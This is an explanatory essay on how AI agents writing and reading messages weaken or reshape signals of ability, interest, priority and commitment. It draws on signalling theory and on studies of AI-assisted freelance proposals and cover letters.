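# How messages written and read by AI agents change signals of sincerity, priority and commitment

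## Why effort in a message carries information

People judge a message by its wording and by how much work they think went into it. A tailored job application, a careful apology or a detailed reply has usually counted for more than a form letter with the same sentiment. AI agents, AI systems that write, read, negotiate or act for a person or organisation (the agent's principal), can now produce such messages in seconds. Economists and political scientists have studied when a message is credible since the 1970s, and many of their answers depend on what the sender gives up to send it.

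Suppose a municipal engineer wants a half-hour meeting with a hydrologist she has never met. She reads two of his papers, notices that the rainfall record in one stops in 2011, and writes 150 words asking whether the later years would change his estimate for her river. This takes her forty minutes. Now suppose she instead tells an agent to find her a meeting with someone who knows about flood models. The agent finds the papers, notices the same gap and sends him the same 150 words. It also sends individually tailored messages to fifty-nine other hydrologists. The first hydrologist receives the same text either way and can't tell from it how it was produced.

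He can still check what the text states after the change of author, and the rainfall record does stop in 2011. But he can no longer infer what he used to from the forty minutes. He could infer ability, since only someone who understood the paper would have found the gap. The effort was also a sincerity signal, meaning evidence that the sender has the feeling or intention her message expresses, in this case a real wish for his advice. It was a priority signal as well, meaning evidence of how much this matter and this recipient count for her compared with others, because she could have spent the time on something or someone else. And he might have taken it as a sign of commitment, expecting her to turn up on Thursday with her questions ready. In the strict sense, a commitment is an undertaking that makes a future action more likely because breaking it would leave the person who gave it worse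 off.

One of these inferences can easily be true while another is false. A first-rate engineer may write to sixty people, and a devoted student may write badly. Someone who sincerely wants the meeting on Monday may have lost interest by Thursday. Effort supports each inference in a different way, and making writing easier weakens some of them more than others.

### Costly signals

The standard account of why effort carries information comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and often does not find out until well after hiring. But the employer can observe things the applicant has acquired, such as education, at some cost in money, time or strain. Spence's critical assumption is that this cost is lower for applicants with more ability. Otherwise, all applicants would face the same wages and costs and acquire the same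 amount of education, so the employer would learn nothing from it. A costly signal is an action that informs because it would not be worth its cost to a sender who lacks the quality it indicates. The sender need not intend it as a signal, and may simply want to write a good letter.

Spence illustrated his argument with two groups of applicants, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. Education does not raise productivity in this example, but a given amount of it, y, costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants stay away if 2 minus the required level is less than 1, so the level must exceed 1. The more productive applicants will reach it if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore produces a separating outcome, in which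 different kinds of sender send different messages, and the employer's experience with the people he hires confirms the rule he started from. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 uses up more of the more productive applicants' resources without improving the sorting.

The same model also allows pooling, where different kinds of sender send the same message. If the employer treats anyone below a modest requirement as unproductive, everybody may find it worthwhile to meet the requirement, which can then persist indefinitely even though it conveys no information. With equal numbers in the two groups, this can happen with any requirement below 0.5. A cover letter that every applicant must send and no employer learns from would be an example.

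### Showing ability

A small example shows what happens to such a signal when AI reduces the effort of writing. In it, any sender would put in up to 10 units of effort to have the reader believe she is able. Each unit of letter quality takes an able sender 1 unit of effort and a less able sender 2. A letter of quality 5 would take the less able sender 10 units, as much as she could gain from it, so she has no reason to write one. The able sender needs only 5 units for the same gain, so she writes it. The reader can therefore infer that anyone who sends a letter of quality 5 is able.

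If an AI tool then cuts the effort per unit of quality to 0.10 points for the able sender and 0.11 for the less able one, a letter of quality 5 takes the less able sender only 0.55 points of effort. She will gladly make that effort for a gain of 10. To deter her, the letter must reach a quality of about 91, where her effort is again 10. A letter of that quality takes the able sender about 9.1 points of effort, nearly twice as much as before, even though each unit of quality now takes her a tenth of the effort.

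The rule behind this arithmetic appears in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), which models applicants who can buy AI help that the employer cannot see. The lowest message quality that distinguishes stronger senders from weaker ones is the one at which imitation would leave a weaker sender no better off. Vaccari assumes that AI saves weaker senders more effort, which narrows the gap between them and stronger senders. Vaccari shows that the result can be worse than signalling without AI, even though the reader still identifies everyone correctly, because the extra production outweighs the savings.

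The tool does this damage by narrowing the relative gap between the two senders' effort; lower effort alone would not cause it. Had the tool cut their effort per point of quality in proportion, to 0.10 and 0.20, a quality of 50 would have separated them. The letters would have been far better, and the able sender's total effort would have been 5, the same as when she wrote by hand.

But letters cannot improve without end. If the highest possible quality is 20, the weaker sender can reach it with an effort of 2.20, and the able sender cannot write a better letter. Separation then fails. It would also fail with the proportional cut, because the weaker sender could reach 20 with an effort of 4. Spence had already found a similar failure. If applicants can acquire education only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit does not set the productive group apart, and three units cost that group more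 than the higher wage repays. A signal of ability therefore requires more than a difference in the effort senders need. There must also be an available level of the signal that able senders find worth reaching and weaker senders do not.

In Vaccari's fuller model, applicants choose whether to pay for the tool. Weaker applicants save more by using it, so they start using it at a level of letter quality where stronger applicants still write by hand. Over that range, weaker applicants can improve their letters more easily than stronger ones can, so a slightly better letter doesn't show that its writer is stronger. To distinguish herself, a stronger applicant has to write a much better letter, and if recognition isn't worth that much effort, she sends the same letter as weaker applicants. There are also intermediate outcomes, in which some weaker applicants send this shared letter and the rest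 send a basic one.

Senders are not necessarily worse off without the old signal. Suppose that half of them are able and that a reader who cannot tell them apart treats everyone as average, which is worth 5 to each sender. An able sender who set herself apart by writing by hand ended up with 10 minus 5, the same as if nobody had written a letter. If she does so with AI, she ends up with 0.9. By Spence's condition, able senders gain from signalling only if they make up less than half of the population when they write by hand, and less than one in eleven when they write with AI. The reader's interest is different because he wants the sorting and does not have to write the letters.

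### Showing interest

In a second example, two people can write a request with equal effort, but one wants the meeting more. Measured in the same units as effort, the meeting is worth 10 to the keen person and 4 to the indifferent one. If a request unavoidably takes slightly more than 4 units of effort, only the keen person makes one, for a net gain of almost 6. The website Thought Economics quotes Spence's own illustration, about cultures in which a young man shows his interest in a woman by camping outside her house for days. Suitors who don't much care go home, though the nights are presumably just as cold for those who stay.

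Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse*, an essay for general readers, takes from evolutionary theory the rule that a reliable signal must make fakers give up more than honest senders do. That is right for signals of ability but too narrow for signals of interest, where an honest sender may give up exactly as much as a faker would but have more reason to do so. In both cases, a requirement separates the honest sender from the faker when it lies between the most that each would be willing to send. That maximum is what the sender gains from being believed, divided by what she gives up for each unit of the signal.

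| Situation | Unit cost, with the quality / without it | Gain, with the quality / without it | Levels that separate | Least cost to the sender who has the quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, by hand | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| Ability, AI cuts costs in proportion | 0.10 / 0.20 | 10 / 10 | 50 to 100 | 5 |
| Ability, AI narrows the difference | 0.10 / 0.11 | 10 / 10 | about 91 to 100 | about 9.1 |
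| Interest | 1 / 1 | 10 / 4 | 4 to 10 | just over 4 |

Effort can show ability because it is easier for more able senders, and it can show interest because more interested senders value the result more. In the example of interest, a fee of 4.50 could replace the effort, as long as a unit of money means about the same to both people. In the example of ability, no fee would work, because both senders gain 10 from being believed and would pay the fee in the same money, so any fee would deter both or neither. To show ability, a sender needs to produce something that is still harder for less able senders. Vaccari's example is a supervised work trial, a form of hard evidence, which is evidence that AI cannot easily produce for someone.

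Many real letters reflected both the sender's interest and their suitability. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) describe tailored cover letters this way, as letters that workers can send when they are both interested in a job and well suited to it. Their data from the freelance platform Freelancer.com show that employers paid far less for such tailoring after language models spread than before. Employers could use a tailored letter without separating the two qualities, but they have to separate them when replacing it, because each quality needs a different substitute.

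When sincere people put more effort into a message, it is more often because they care more about the result than because they find the message easier to write. A person who regrets what she did usually cares more about repairing the friendship than one who does not, so she will spend longer on the apology. She may also find the right words more easily, because she has already been thinking about the matter. If an agent writes the apology, finding the words becomes almost equally easy for both people. The person with regrets still cares more, but she no longer has the chance to show it by spending longer on the apology.

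### Messages that cost nothing

A message that takes no effort to send and doesn't bind the sender to anything is called cheap talk. In theory, it can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver does not, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth. Under the paper's assumptions, these ranges can become more informative as the two parties' interests move closer together.

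A simple version of the model shows why coarse reports of urgency can stay informative when exact ones can't. Requests range in urgency from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The hydrologist wants to give each request the attention its urgency deserves, but every sender wants 10 points more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the attention given and the amount it wants. If senders reported exact numbers and he believed them, each would add 10. He would learn to subtract 10, they would add more, and the numbers would become meaningless. Suppose instead that senders call requests below 30 "routine" and those above 30 "urgent", and that he gives them 15 and 65 points of attention, the averages of the two ranges. A sender at exactly 30 wants 40 points, which is 25 away from either amount, so she is indifferent between the two words. Senders below 30 prefer "routine", and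 those above 30 prefer "urgent". If the senders' bias shrinks from 10 points to 5, three grades become possible. If it reaches 25, no wording conveys any information about urgency.

So a message that takes no effort to send can still carry most of what the reader needs between close colleagues, but it may carry nothing between strangers competing for the same half hour. The example of ability is the extreme case. The less able sender gains 10 from being believed, just as the able one does, so both would choose the most flattering words. This applies even if writing still takes a little effort. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel on which misreporting lowers the sender's payoff, and as that loss becomes small, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. Spending a few seconds approving an agent's draft would therefore not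 restore the signal.

Facts that the reader can verify belong to neither category. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. The engineer's remark about the rainfall record states a fact that the hydrologist can verify. It would be just as useful to him if an agent had written it, except that he could no longer credit the engineer with noticing it.

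### Costs already paid and costs still at stake

Effort already spent on a message does not commit anybody to future action. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leader can make a threat or promise believable. Leaders can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will be punished only if they fail to follow through, for instance by making a public threat that voters at home would punish them for abandoning. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) credits Fearon with clarifying the distinction between commitment and signalling, which scholars of international relations had often muddled.

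The forty minutes the engineer spent on the message give her no reason to keep the meeting, because she cannot get them back either way. Suppose that by Thursday the meeting is worth 2 to her and something else has come up that is worth 3. She will cancel, unless there is a cancellation charge of 5. Her effort was evidence to the hydrologist of how much she wanted the meeting when she wrote, but it predicts whether she will come only because people who want a meeting tend to attend. A cancellation charge changes her incentives on the day, and it works equally well whether she or an agent typed the message, as long as she really has to pay it.

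In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war, judged at the outset. Someone who has raised the penalty for retreating may be unable to retreat when she should. Fearon also noted that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis, so the result describes an ideal case.

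In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that Fearon's distinction combines two separate ones, which are whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what she does. Separating them gives two more mechanisms. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender commits to bear in the future whatever she does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are ones she pays now and recovers by keeping her word, such as a deposit that the engineer gets back when she arrives. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a signal more credible when the costs were high. When the costs were low, only reducible costs made a signal more credible than one that cost nothing. The experiments concerned international politics, so the numbers may not apply to requests for meetings. The pattern still roughly matches the example of interest,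 in which an expense of 1 deters nobody and one of just over 4 deters everyone who doesn't care.

Wasted time can sustain later good behaviour in one way, by making a partner slow to replace. *Building trust by wasting time* (Bergstrom, Kerr and Lachmann, 2006) models pairs of strangers who can cooperate or exploit each other. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 2. If one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 3 and the victim loses 1 and leaves, so the exploiter has to find a new partner. If a round takes an hour and finding a new partner takes ten minutes, exploitation yields 3 every seventy minutes and cooperation yields 2 every sixty, so exploitation is the better strategy. Cooperation becomes better once a new partnership takes more than half an hour to start, and a custom of courtship lasting more than twenty minutes would add enough time. The courtship protects the partnership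 even if it reveals nothing about either person, because anyone who betrays a partner must go through it again with someone else.

On this account, an agent that conducts the preliminaries in seconds removes information and also a deterrent to walking out. The model leaves out reputation, since its players never recognise one another. Where a betrayed partner can warn others, the wasted time matters less. Spence made a related point about the job market he modelled, where applicants appear too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals and the cost of the signal takes the place of reputation.

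### Who writes and who reads

So far we have assumed that the reader is a person. But the writer, the reader, both or neither may delegate to an agent, and these four arrangements affect the reader's inferences differently.

When one person writes to another, both spend time. The hydrologist can take the engineer's forty minutes of writing as evidence that she gives the matter some priority. If his reply takes up her point about the later rainfall years, she learns the same about him. The time each letter takes also limits how many he receives, because she cannot write sixty like it in a day.

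When an agent writes and a person reads, that limit disappears only for the sender. If the hydrologist needs three minutes to read and judge each message, sixty of them take him three hours, though their senders put in almost no effort. Since he cannot tell which ones a person laboured over, he has to discount them all. The engineer who still writes by hand then gets less credit for the same work, which gives her good reason to stop. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that delegating to AI can make sense for each individual and still add up to a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Whether this is true of letters depends on the numbers. In the example of ability, with equal shares of able and less able senders, the senders as a group are better off once nobody makes the effort, and the reader is worse off.

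When a person writes and an agent reads, the recipient may never see the writer's effort. An agent that reduces the engineer's letter to "requests thirty minutes, flood model, flexible on dates" passes on the request but drops the evidence of her ability and interest. Even if the agent were told to report that the letter engages closely with the 2011 record, the hydrologist would be relying on its judgement that the care was the engineer's own. The engineer also loses the sign of interest that a human reader's attention used to give her, and she has less reason to take trouble over the letter if she suspects that no person will see it.

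When agents write and read a message, neither principal puts effort into it. The agents can still compare calendars, exchange facts that either can check, and use coarse labels where their principals want roughly the same thing. Agreeing on priority is harder when the principals are strangers. If marking a request "urgent" takes no effort, carries no penalty and moves it up the hydrologist's list, the engineer's agent has reason to mark all sixty messages urgent, and the agents of everyone else who wants the hydrologist's Thursday afternoon have the same reason to mark theirs.

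## The view that cheap writing removes a signal people relied on

If a convincing letter takes seconds to produce, the recipient loses information she used to act on, and she can't recover it by reading more carefully. This view holds only if recipients relied on the effort behind a message and that effort was correlated with something they wanted. Hiring offers the best test because online job markets record how long applicants spent on a letter, whom the employer chose and whether the work got done, while apologies and requests for meetings leave no such record.

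Employers look for signals because they rarely hire on price alone. In Fortune's *Is the cover letter dead* (2026), the economist Judd Kessler describes the labour market as a "hidden market", one that allocates something valuable without simply giving it to the highest bidder. The hydrologist's free half hour is allocated this way too. Galdin and Silbert found that even on Freelancer.com, where applicants name their own price, the lowest bidder won fewer than a quarter of the jobs awarded before ChatGPT.

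### What tailoring was worth to employers

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An employer describes the task, and applicants reply with a short written proposal and a bid, the price they would charge. The researchers split their sample of about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the platform gave some paying members a button that drafts a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Unlike employers, the researchers can see who used it.

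To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal against its job post on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. Five questions concern the particular job: whether the applicant read the details, wrote for this post, understood the goal, grasped the difficulty, and offered a plan or a relevant question. The other four concern relevant skills, evidence of experience, English and tone. Scores on the job-specific questions count double, but they drop to zero if the proposal differs by less than 4% from another one by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small set of proposals that people also scored, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

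They measure effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and her application. The measure is crude, and before ChatGPT it gave usable times for only about 60% of applications. The average was a minute and a half. Even that small effort could still distinguish applicants, because they spend it again on every job and seldom win. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that about 0.7% of bids on the same platform led to an offer in early 2023. At that rate, a minute and a half per application adds up to more than three and a half hours of writing for each job won.

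One employer wanted an online shop where customers could choose the colour of a blanket, add names and upload photos. One applicant spent 33 seconds on a proposal that listed web technologies and linked to earlier sites, and it scored 6. Another applicant spent a little over two minutes, went through the options customers would need and asked whether an existing theme would do or the shop needed its own app. That proposal was written in noticeably worse English but scored 14.8.

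Before ChatGPT, the same worker's applications scored higher when she spent longer on them, and employers favoured higher scores. Scoring one standard deviation higher (about three points) raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Nearly all of this effect came from tailoring the application to the job. A standard deviation on the five job-specific questions was worth $27 to employers, compared with less than $7 on the four general questions. A worker can reuse a well-written paragraph in every application but has to write job-specific remarks, such as one about blanket colours, anew each time.

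Employers also had good reason to care about the score. Among roughly 8,200 workers who got the job, those who scored three points higher were about five percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating, after controlling for reputation, bid and country. When the researchers also controlled for time spent on the application, the link between score and rating shrank by 41%. Much of the score's value to employers therefore came from reflecting how long the applicant had worked on the text.

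| Measure | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 overall, 11.9 with the platform's tool |
| Cut in bid with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the platform's tool, −0.24 with it |
| Rise in chance of five-star completion for three more points | about 5 percentage points | under 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero |

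The later sample of completed jobs is smaller, at about 1,700, but large enough to show an effect of the earlier size. Time spent still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, so diligent applicants were still the better choice, but employers could no longer identify them from their proposals.

When workers wrote proposals with the platform's tool, spending more time even went with a lower score. For a job involving a car-finance website, a proposal written with the tool and sent after 31 seconds scored 14.8, while one written without it in over two minutes scored 10.9. One possible reason extra time went with lower scores is that the tool's drafts already match the job post so closely that a worker who changes them is more likely to remove a matching detail than to add one.

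Proposals' scores were more spread out in 2024 than before ChatGPT, so this was not pooling in the strict sense, where all proposals look alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they learned much less about the applicant from the difference.

### A simulated market without the signal

Comparing the two periods doesn't show who would have got the jobs if only the signal had changed. Language models also changed coding work itself, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, assuming, as Spence did, that effort comes more easily to abler workers. For each job, a worker has an ability and a cost, which is the least she would accept to do it. She chooses her bid and how much effort to put into her proposal. The employer sees the bid and the proposal, whose quality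 depends on her effort and on luck.

Workers' ability and costs can't be observed directly, so the researchers inferred them from the workers' choices. Suppose a bid of $100 wins 1% of the time, and each extra dollar lowers that chance by 0.02 percentage points. If this is the worker's best bid, she must stand to make $50 after costs by winning, because gaining an extra dollar 1% of the time would then exactly offset losing $50 another 0.02% of the time. Her cost is therefore $50. Now suppose another minute on the proposal would raise her chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points. With $50 at stake, that is worth 5 cents to her. If she stops after two minutes, the next minute must be as burdensome to her as losing 5 cents. A worker with the same prospects who stops after one minute finds effort harder, and the model counts her as less able.

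By these estimates, employers valued one standard deviation of ability at $52. The tailoring score had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation, country and time of arrival together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs (a correlation of 0.19).

The researchers then simulated the same market with employers learning nothing from proposals. Workers compete on their bids, and employers judge each one by the average ability of workers with the same visible characteristics. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lose most, at 24%, because they can't afford to underbid. Wages fall by 5%. Workers' surplus (their earnings minus their costs) falls by 4%, even though they no longer spend time on proposals. Employers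 gain slightly because lower wages more than make up for worse hires, but total surplus falls by 1%.

These figures come from a simulation that uses data from before ChatGPT and assumes the signal disappears completely. In the real market of 2024, tailoring was still worth more than half of what it had been. The simulation also gives employers no new way to identify able workers. The 19% and 14% therefore describe an extreme case, not a measured change in who got work. The average winning bid on the platform fell by about 5% between the two periods, but bids in general fell by nearly as much, so the drop does little to confirm the model.

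### What happened when the writing tool arrived

Cui and colleagues studied 5.5 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and PHP programming from the months around the launch of the platform's tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how many words a letter shared with the job post, giving rarer words more weight. Only members on certain plans had the tool, so they could compare workers with and without it. Using the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The statistical evidence for this gain is weak, and the advantage of having the tool faded after two months.

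Over the same period, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation between tailoring and job offers fell by 79%. Yet workers used the tool for only about 17% of the letters they sent after the launch. The correlations fell by much more than that because employers who can't tell which letters were written with the tool have reason to doubt every good letter.

In a numerical example from the researchers' model, half the workers have a tool that raises the quality of a letter by one unit, and differences in ability and luck otherwise contribute equally to quality. Before the tool existed, a letter two units above average suggested a worker one unit abler than average. Once the tool exists, an employer who receives the same letter should put the chance that the sender had the tool at 68%, and lower his estimate of her ability from 1 unit above average to 0.66.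 He should lower it just as much for a worker who wrote an equally good letter without the tool. The engineer who still writes to the hydrologist herself is in that worker's position.

The fall in correlation comes from comparing the periods before and after the tool appeared, so it could partly reflect OpenAI's release of GPT-4, a much better general-purpose model than its predecessor, five weeks earlier. The estimate was similar after accounting separately for GPT-4. The data begin about seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, so tailoring may already have lost some of its value.

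Employers partly turned to work histories. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's rank by the platform's review score rose by about 5%, a small change compared with the halving for tailoring, and the correlation with offers did not rise. Still, the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed task did not change, and Cui and colleagues suggest that employers coped by relying on other signals.

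That reading is possible, but steady totals are weak evidence for it. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled falls by only 1.5% when the signal vanishes, because employers still hire somebody. They hire different people, which the totals don't show. Work histories also can't help workers who have never had a job on the platform. In the simulation, these workers get hired about 7% less often without the signal, and those with the best reputations about 2% more often.

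Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. When the same worker spent three and a half minutes longer on a draft, her chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, a difference equal to about half the average chance. Cui and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect, since people may edit more carefully when a job suits them. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that extra time lowers the tailoring score of a tool-written proposal. Both can be true if editing improves something the tailoring score misses, or if the employer can see from the rest of the application that the worker suits the job. In either case, editing time was associated with something employers wanted, so it would be an exaggeration to say that employers learn nothing from AI-assisted applications.

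### Better letters without more interviews

A full-length cover letter might reveal more about its writer than a short freelance proposal does. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on such letters. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing that the students had worked under different conditions.

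Application letters that students wrote with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than those written without it, a marginally significant difference. Weaker letters gained more than strong ones, which narrowed the differences between applicants, as the view predicts. But recruiters were not significantly more inclined to invite the students who had used ChatGPT. The opening and closing paragraphs improved most clearly. The section on the applicant's motivation had the strongest link with an invitation, but it did not improve significantly, even though students asked for help with its content in nearly three-quarters of the conversations.

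The experiment is too small to show that AI improves only the parts of a letter that don't matter and that the important part remains informative. Its estimate for the motivation section is a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain larger than the one in the closing paragraph. The students also had only ChatGPT 3.5, which was the most advanced free version in spring 2024 but is far weaker than the models available in late 2026.

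In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues asked 401 recruiters to rate five letters each from a pool of twelve. Some recruiters knew nothing about ChatGPT's role, some knew only that it had helped with certain letters, and some knew which ones. Recruiters who had to guess were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Those who knew which letters were assisted did not rate them lower, but they rated unassisted letters higher than the guessing recruiters had. The difference was largest for the best unassisted letters, whose writers they were much more willing to interview.

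This supports the view more directly than the first experiment does, because it suggests that recruiters valued knowing that an applicant had written a good letter herself and could not tell this from the text. But only four of the twelve letters were in the top third, two of them assisted, so the quirks of a single letter could explain much of the result. The recruiters were also answering a paid survey rather than filling a real vacancy.

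### From ability to sincerity and priority

Kessler notes in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* that a cover letter used to signal both the candidate's quality and her interest in the role. Tailoring scores do not separate the two, because a proposal can score high if its writer understood the job post or if she cared enough to read it. Cui and colleagues therefore say that employers may have taken tailoring as a sign of productivity, interest or a good match.

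"Ability" in Galdin and Silbert's model includes interest in the work as well as skill. Galdin and Silbert infer a worker's ability for a particular job from how readily she puts in effort. They account separately for financial interest, since a worker with more money to gain from winning has more reason to try, and her bid reveals how much she stands to gain. But a worker who enjoys the subject will find reading the job post less of a chore, and the model counts that as ability. Some of the information employers lost may therefore have been about interest rather than skill.

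The argument is probably stronger for priority. Able people may keep some advantage when they write with AI, but when a tool writes the letter in half a minute, nobody has to give up the time that used to show priority. Work histories can't replace that signal, because a five-star record shows that a programmer is good but not whether she wants this job more than the next one. Freelancer.com also limits members' monthly bids, so each application still uses up something scarce, but the engineer's agent has no such limit on its sixty messages.

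The small overall loss in the simulation should not reassure the hydrologist either. Employers in the simulation break even because they pay lower wages when they can no longer recognise the best applicants. The hydrologist gets no similar compensation if he gives his Thursday afternoon to the wrong person.

The evidence is weakest on sincerity. A completed job shows whether the employer was right about the worker, but none of these studies has a comparable measure for apologies. Getting one would need a study of whether people who put more effort into wording their apologies behaved better afterwards. Also, more than 99.9% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from workers who had never worked for that employer, while most apologies are between people who know each other and have much more than the text to go on.

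The motivation section is the part of a cover letter closest to a statement of sincere feeling. When recruiters in the second Dutch experiment knew that an applicant had written without help, they rated every other part of the letter higher, but the increase for motivation was too small to be statistically significant. It was somewhat clearer among the best letters. The experiment therefore gives only slight evidence that readers take unassisted writing as proof of a genuine motive, as distinct from competence. Recruiters may also be more skeptical than most readers, since every applicant has a reason to profess enthusiasm.

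Galdin and Silbert do not expect the same damage everywhere, because they attribute it to fierce competition in which every applicant uses the tool to look as good as possible. In a market where workers can find jobs more easily, they think the same tools could improve matching by helping people say which kinds of work they want. By that reasoning, AI-written letters should cause the hydrologist the most trouble when strangers are competing for his time, and much less when a colleague's agent writes to him about a project they both want to finish.

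## The view that AI assistance can preserve or improve the signal

Readers of unassisted letters also rewarded writers for things the readers had no reason to want, such as free time, fluency and having grown up speaking the right language. If AI evens out these differences but not those in ability or interest, a reader could learn more from assisted letters than from unassisted ones. Whether that happens depends mainly on which writers AI helps most.

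### What effort measured besides merit

In the earlier example about interest, the keen person valued a meeting at 10 and the indifferent person valued it at 4. Suppose the keen person works two jobs, so each unit of effort is a burden of 3 for her rather than 1. She would put in at most 3.3 units, while the indifferent person would still put in up to 4, so a reader who judges interest by effort would pick the wrong person.

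Signals of ability can fail in the same way. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview with their colleague Bo Cowgill, the economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss the possibility that able people have more valuable uses for their time. An able applicant may then write faster but give up more for each hour she spends, so Spence's assumption that she gives up less overall to send the signal may not hold.

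Language is a more visible problem. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, studied an online labour market where more than 80% of new jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. Employers were less likely to hire people whose résumés had more grammatical errors. Without writing help, newcomers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia were about twice as likely as those from other countries to find work in their first four weeks. This gap does not prove that hiring was unfair, because employers also gave American workers higher ratings afterwards (9.1 out of 10, against 8.5 for workers elsewhere). But grammatical errors such as missing articles are poor evidence of how well a programmer writes code.

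The complaint about fluency applies less to some markets, such as the one Galdin and Silbert studied, where employers paid far more for tailoring than for good English and a suitable tone. A flawed signal can also be better than what replaces it. In an article from Columbia Business School, the management scholar Nataliya Wright warns that evaluators who can no longer rely on text may fall back on gender, race or the name of a university. The fairness argument is therefore a reason to want a better signal, but it doesn't show that AI provides one.

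### Why it matters who gets the most help

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, set out conditions under which it would. In their model, a sender writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan, and a reader tries to judge her expertise from its quality:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The AI boost is the amount by which AI improves a particular sender's pitch, and noise is luck. The reader knows that AI is available but not how much it helped this sender. All senders gain equally from a better impression and find effort equally burdensome, so they all put in the same effort. The reader can work out how much that is and subtract it, which leaves him with a mixture of expertise, boost and luck. His average squared error is then

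error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, and variance measures how widely something is spread. If pitches revealed expertise perfectly, ρ would be 1 and the error zero. If they revealed nothing, the reader could only guess the average for everyone, and the error would equal the whole variance of expertise.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, expertise accounts for half of the variation in pitches, so the error is 0.50. AI boosts with a variance of 0.5 that are unrelated to expertise act as extra noise. Expertise then accounts for 40% of the variation, and the error rises to 0.60.

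The result changes if the boost from AI depends on expertise. In this example, a covariance of 0.5 between the two means that someone with one more unit of expertise gets, on average, half a unit more help from AI, so the quality of her pitch rises by 1.5 units. Less of the boost is now unrelated to expertise, so AI also adds less noise, and the error falls to about 0.36. With a covariance of −0.3, AI helps novices more. One more unit of expertise then raises quality by only 0.7 units, and the error is about 0.74.

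| Covariance of boost and expertise | Gain in quality per unit of expertise | Variance from everything else | Reader's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| +0.21 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 0.50 |
| +0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.36 |

With these numbers, AI improves the reader's judgement only if the covariance exceeds about 0.21. AI must help experts enough more than novices to make up for the noise that uneven help adds. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the reader could subtract that amount and his error would stay at 0.50, however large the improvement.

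In principle, a strongly negative covariance could also help, because a reader who knew that novices now wrote the best pitches could reverse the ranking. In this example, that would require boosts to be at least twice as widely spread as expertise, and Cowgill and his co-authors think such cases are unlikely.

AI can reduce both the reader's errors and the senders' effort. With a covariance of 0.5, pitches differ so much in quality that the reader raises his estimate by only 0.43 for each extra point, down from 0.50. Senders therefore gain less from trying to impress him and each put in about a seventh less effort, yet he judges them more accurately.

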